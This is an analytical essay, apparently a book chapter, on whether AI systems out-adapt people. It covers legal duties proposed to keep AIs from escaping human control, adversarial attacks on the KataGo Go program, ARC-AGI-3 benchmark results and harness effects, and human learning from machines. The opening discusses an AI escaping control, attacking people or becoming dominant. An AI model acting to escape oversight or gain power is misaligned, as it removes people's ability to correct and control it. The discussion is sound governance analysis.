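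Salib and Goldstein's answer is to attach duties to AIs' rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence, and could require them to report how they use computing power. An AI that owned property would have something to lose by disobeying. Salib and Goldstein would set penalties by how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if the violation had not yet done harm. They would also have people invest in defences, so that the AI would still lose a lot by attacking.

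The duties work partly by slowing the AI's growth, which also keeps the peace in the numerical example. But they depend on courts and governments that can still punish the AI. A contract signed today is useless once nobody is strong enough to enforce it, so the duties would have to keep the AI from becoming dominant.

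## Whether AI systems learn faster than the people they face

Harris and Suo assume that the AI learns far faster than the human. Present AI systems learn faster than people in some respects and more slowly in others, because an AI can improve through several processes that run at very different speeds.

When developers train a model, they set its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The weights usually stay fixed once the model is in use, so anything it learns during a conversation or task lasts only in its record of that conversation or task. Developers also make narrower updates, such as adding training examples to fix a known weakness or changing the software around the model. A system can therefore improve greatly between releases without learning anything lasting from the person it faces. People learn from their own experience and from one another.

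### Computing speed and experience

Harris and Suo base their assumption on electronic speed, which lets an AI process experience quickly, but the AI also has to get that experience. The time it takes to learn something is roughly the number of rounds of experience required multiplied by the length of each round.

In the quantity game, an AI that closes a tenth of the gap to its best response each round needs 22 rounds to close 90 percent of it. If the market opens once a day, that takes 22 days, no matter how fast the AI computes. An AI that closes half the gap each round needs only four days, even if it computes a million times more slowly.

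Fast computation is a large advantage when an AI can produce its own experience. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) gave people and a small neural network the same kind of puzzle. The player makes ten moves through a network of linked nodes, and each move gains or loses points. The best strategy is to accept three early losses, because they lead to links worth 400 points each. In five minutes, people practised on six networks, while the AI made 20,000 attempts on a set of 1,000. At the people's pace of 50 seconds per network, 20,000 attempts would have taken more than eleven days.

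The program found the best strategy, but only one of the 600 people in groups without machines did. Lack of practice probably wasn't the whole reason, because people took paths with three losses less often than if they had chosen at random, and Brinkmann and colleagues found no significant evidence that more practice reduced this bias. The program didn't have this bias, so its success came from how it explored as well as from how fast it ran.

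An AI's speed advantage shrinks when every round requires a reply from a real person. The AI can get around this by practising on simulated people, as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did. It can also play many people at once to collect more rounds a day, which helps if people behave alike and its developers train it on the results.

### A Go program that stood still

The clearest case of people adapting to an AI that didn't adapt to them comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program, the adversary, in games against copies of KataGo whose weights stayed fixed during play.

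KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and the amount of search is measured in visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At that setting, it lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games to the adversary. At 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour even on high-end home hardware, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

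The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the records of these games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

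This reverses the roles in Harris and Suo's model. KataGo was the fixed player, with a policy it had learned by playing against itself, and the human found a response that its training had not prepared it for. Its much greater strength didn't make up for its inability to learn during or between games.

The case is weaker evidence that people learn faster than machines, because a machine discovered KataGo's weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The human expert worked out the trick from the adversary's games and used it against other programs.

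KataGo's developers responded in mid-December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023, a new version that searched only 32 visits per move won all 50 games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the same trick.

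Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo, put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a new Go program with a different type of neural network. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

| Program | Defence | Attacker's win rate |
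|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% at 4,096 visits; 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Some training on the trick | 47% at 4,096 visits; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More than twice as much of this training | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Further training, with positions from two newer attacks | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% at 65,536 visits |
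| New program | A different type of network | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The defences made attacks require more computation. In the nine-round process, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. One new attack on the final program took less than 5 percent of the computation used to train that program, and it won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Defending against any one attack took little computation, but a defended program could still lose to a variation of it.

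The variations look much alike to people and are about equally easy for them to defend against. Amateurs can learn to recognise the ring and explain the danger to a novice, but KataGo continued to misjudge new versions of it after training on many examples. In this case, people needed much less experience to acquire a general skill. The modified KataGo did retain what it had learned earlier and could beat every previous adversary. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which still included games from all the earlier rounds, so it may have needed to keep training on old games to avoid forgetting.

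The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, and the results don't show whether current versions have the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, a defence that updates the program while an opponent is still looking for a way to beat it, so that the opponent would no longer face a fixed player.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Go programs master one game over a very long training run. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designed a test of how efficiently a system learns something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test as a collection of small turn-based games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal.

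The score depends on how many actions the player takes, not on how long it thinks. It therefore measures the amount of experience needed to learn a skill, separately from computing speed. For each level that an AI completes, its score is:

(actions in the human baseline / actions the AI took)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI scores 25 percent if it takes 20 actions and 1 percent if it takes 100. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more.

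Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation used only games that at least two of them completed on first sight. Its claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games means that every game met this standard, though many individual attempts failed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, so it excludes those who did not finish.

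In March 2026, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a game with five levels, the first level is deliberately easy and carries a fifteenth of the weight. A model could therefore score 0.5 percent by completing only that level in every game, using 3.7 times as many actions as people. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7.

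By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A system could get about the same score by completing every level with 26 percent more actions than the baseline, or by matching people on most levels and failing the rest.

Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same games with the Provider Adapter, a different harness (the software that connects a model to a test). The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories instead of dropping them.

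TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widespread error in news reports, including TNW's own, which compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are not comparable because the two systems had different memories. GPT-5.6 Sol used the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness. The extra memory mattered more than extra reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the adapter, well above its best result on the standard harness.

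The 99.9 percent result is still informative. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites critics who attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimization, but ARC Prize's description of the adapter concerns memory, not hints about the games. The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the adapter may better show how fast a complete system would learn when people encounter it. With the adapter and at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AIs could finish the games.

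Part of this ability came from developers' updates to the software rather than from new weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on the same two memory features for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official harness. According to the news site The Decoder, the official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after each action. A system that loses most of its reasoning after every move can hardly learn quickly, however good its weights are.

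Training between releases complicates the picture further. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made large gains on the test, The Decoder pointed out that the company had developed the model after the format became public. Anthropic could therefore have trained it on similar puzzles, although there is no proof that it did. On a private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 only tied with two other models. A high score may thus combine quick learning during a game with months of preparation for games of that kind. (The human players also brought a lifetime of experience to the test, though not with these puzzles.)

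More recent scores are higher. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, 99.09 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The page doesn't state which harness each model used, and results may come from either, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. These scores therefore don't show how much models have improved on Astra's 62.7 percent.

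The same page shows that this ability is far from universal. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on the foundation's previous test, which used static puzzles, but 2.55 percent on the interactive games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 in the foundation's competition, which limits systems to nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access. The fastest learners on this test are large and expensive. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $340 per game, versus about $13 for a human attempt.

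For a contest between a human and an AI, the main limitation is that the games have no opponent who learns. Their rules are fixed and nothing changes until the player acts. Some games contain moving enemies, and in one maze game Astra, which had access to programming tools, wrote a separate program to predict their patrols. But those patrols follow fixed rules, so they are much like the fixed human in Harris and Suo's model. The results support the part of the model in which an AI quickly works out a fixed environment, but they don't show how quickly it would work out a person who was also trying to work out the AI.

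### What people learn from machines

In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, people who couldn't find the best strategy could learn it from a machine. The researchers formed 30 groups, each a chain of five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three players in the first generation were trained programs. Later players saw the average scores of players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew some players might be machines but not which ones. They watched and copied the chosen player's solutions to four networks, then tried each network themselves.

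In 9 of the 15 groups that began with machines, people were still using the strategy in the last generation, after the machines had gone. The other six groups learned it but later lost it. Many participants could also explain the strategy in writing, and everyone had to apply it to networks they had never seen. A program had needed thousands of attempts to discover the strategy, but a person could learn it from four worked examples. People can therefore benefit from a machine's fast learning without learning as fast themselves, provided they can observe what it does.

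People can learn only some strategies from machines. In pilot studies, they found the simple ones unaided and could not learn or pass on those that required long, exact sequences of moves. Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a success that has not yet given people new intuitions. The machines in the experiment also demonstrated their strategies, whereas an AI opponent would have a reason to hide its methods.

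Professional Go gives a slower example from outside the laboratory. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures "tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when the fates of many groups and areas depend on one another, so that a single move can affect several fights. It was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008 and peaked between 2016 and 2019, after the program AlphaGo beat a top professional. It then settled at a higher level than before, close to that of strong Go programs.

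AlphaGo can't fully explain the rise in tension, which began eight years before its victory. Cerioli and colleagues note that earlier Go programs were improving at that time, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused the change. Higher tension also doesn't necessarily mean better play, since random moves produce a great deal of it and beginners' games have more than experts' games. The results suggest that professionals now accept more complicated positions, as the programs do. Cerioli and colleagues also find that people still make more errors as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low.

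### Which model fits which situation

These differences in speed mean that no single model covers every encounter between people and present AI systems.

| Situation | Who adapts | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| A program with fixed weights, such as KataGo between updates | People | A fixed player, but with the AI in the human's place |
| An algorithm that keeps adjusting, such as ride-share pricing | The algorithm quickly, people slowly | A human who leads by anticipating the response |
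| A program that practised on simulated people and then stopped learning | People | An AI with a reaction rule |
| An AI with good memory in a long task | Both, at uncertain relative speeds | Equals, or a human facing a faster learner |
| Successive AI releases and the institutions that deal with them | AI developers over months, institutions often over years | Bargaining while the AI's advantage grows |

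The long task is the hardest to classify. Astra learned fixed games in fewer actions than people needed, but Yang, Gudavalli and Hu found that none of the models in their card-game experiment seemed to adapt efficiently to its partner. A system with better memory might. Testing this would require using opponents who also learn and counting how many rounds each side takes to respond to a change in the other.

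The comparison between AI releases and institutions is also rough. The best score on the standard harness rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in about six months, while the change in professional Go took years, but a test score doesn't measure bargaining strength. And the people who train the models can decide to slow down or give others time to prepare, which the AI in Harris and Suo's model never does.

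The assumption that the human never adapts is most realistic just after a new system arrives, before people have had time to study it, or when its methods are too complicated for them to learn. Professional Go players could lose games without lasting harm while they caught up. If early losses are permanent, as they might be in a contest over money or territory, a human who needs three years to adapt may do no better than one who never adapts.
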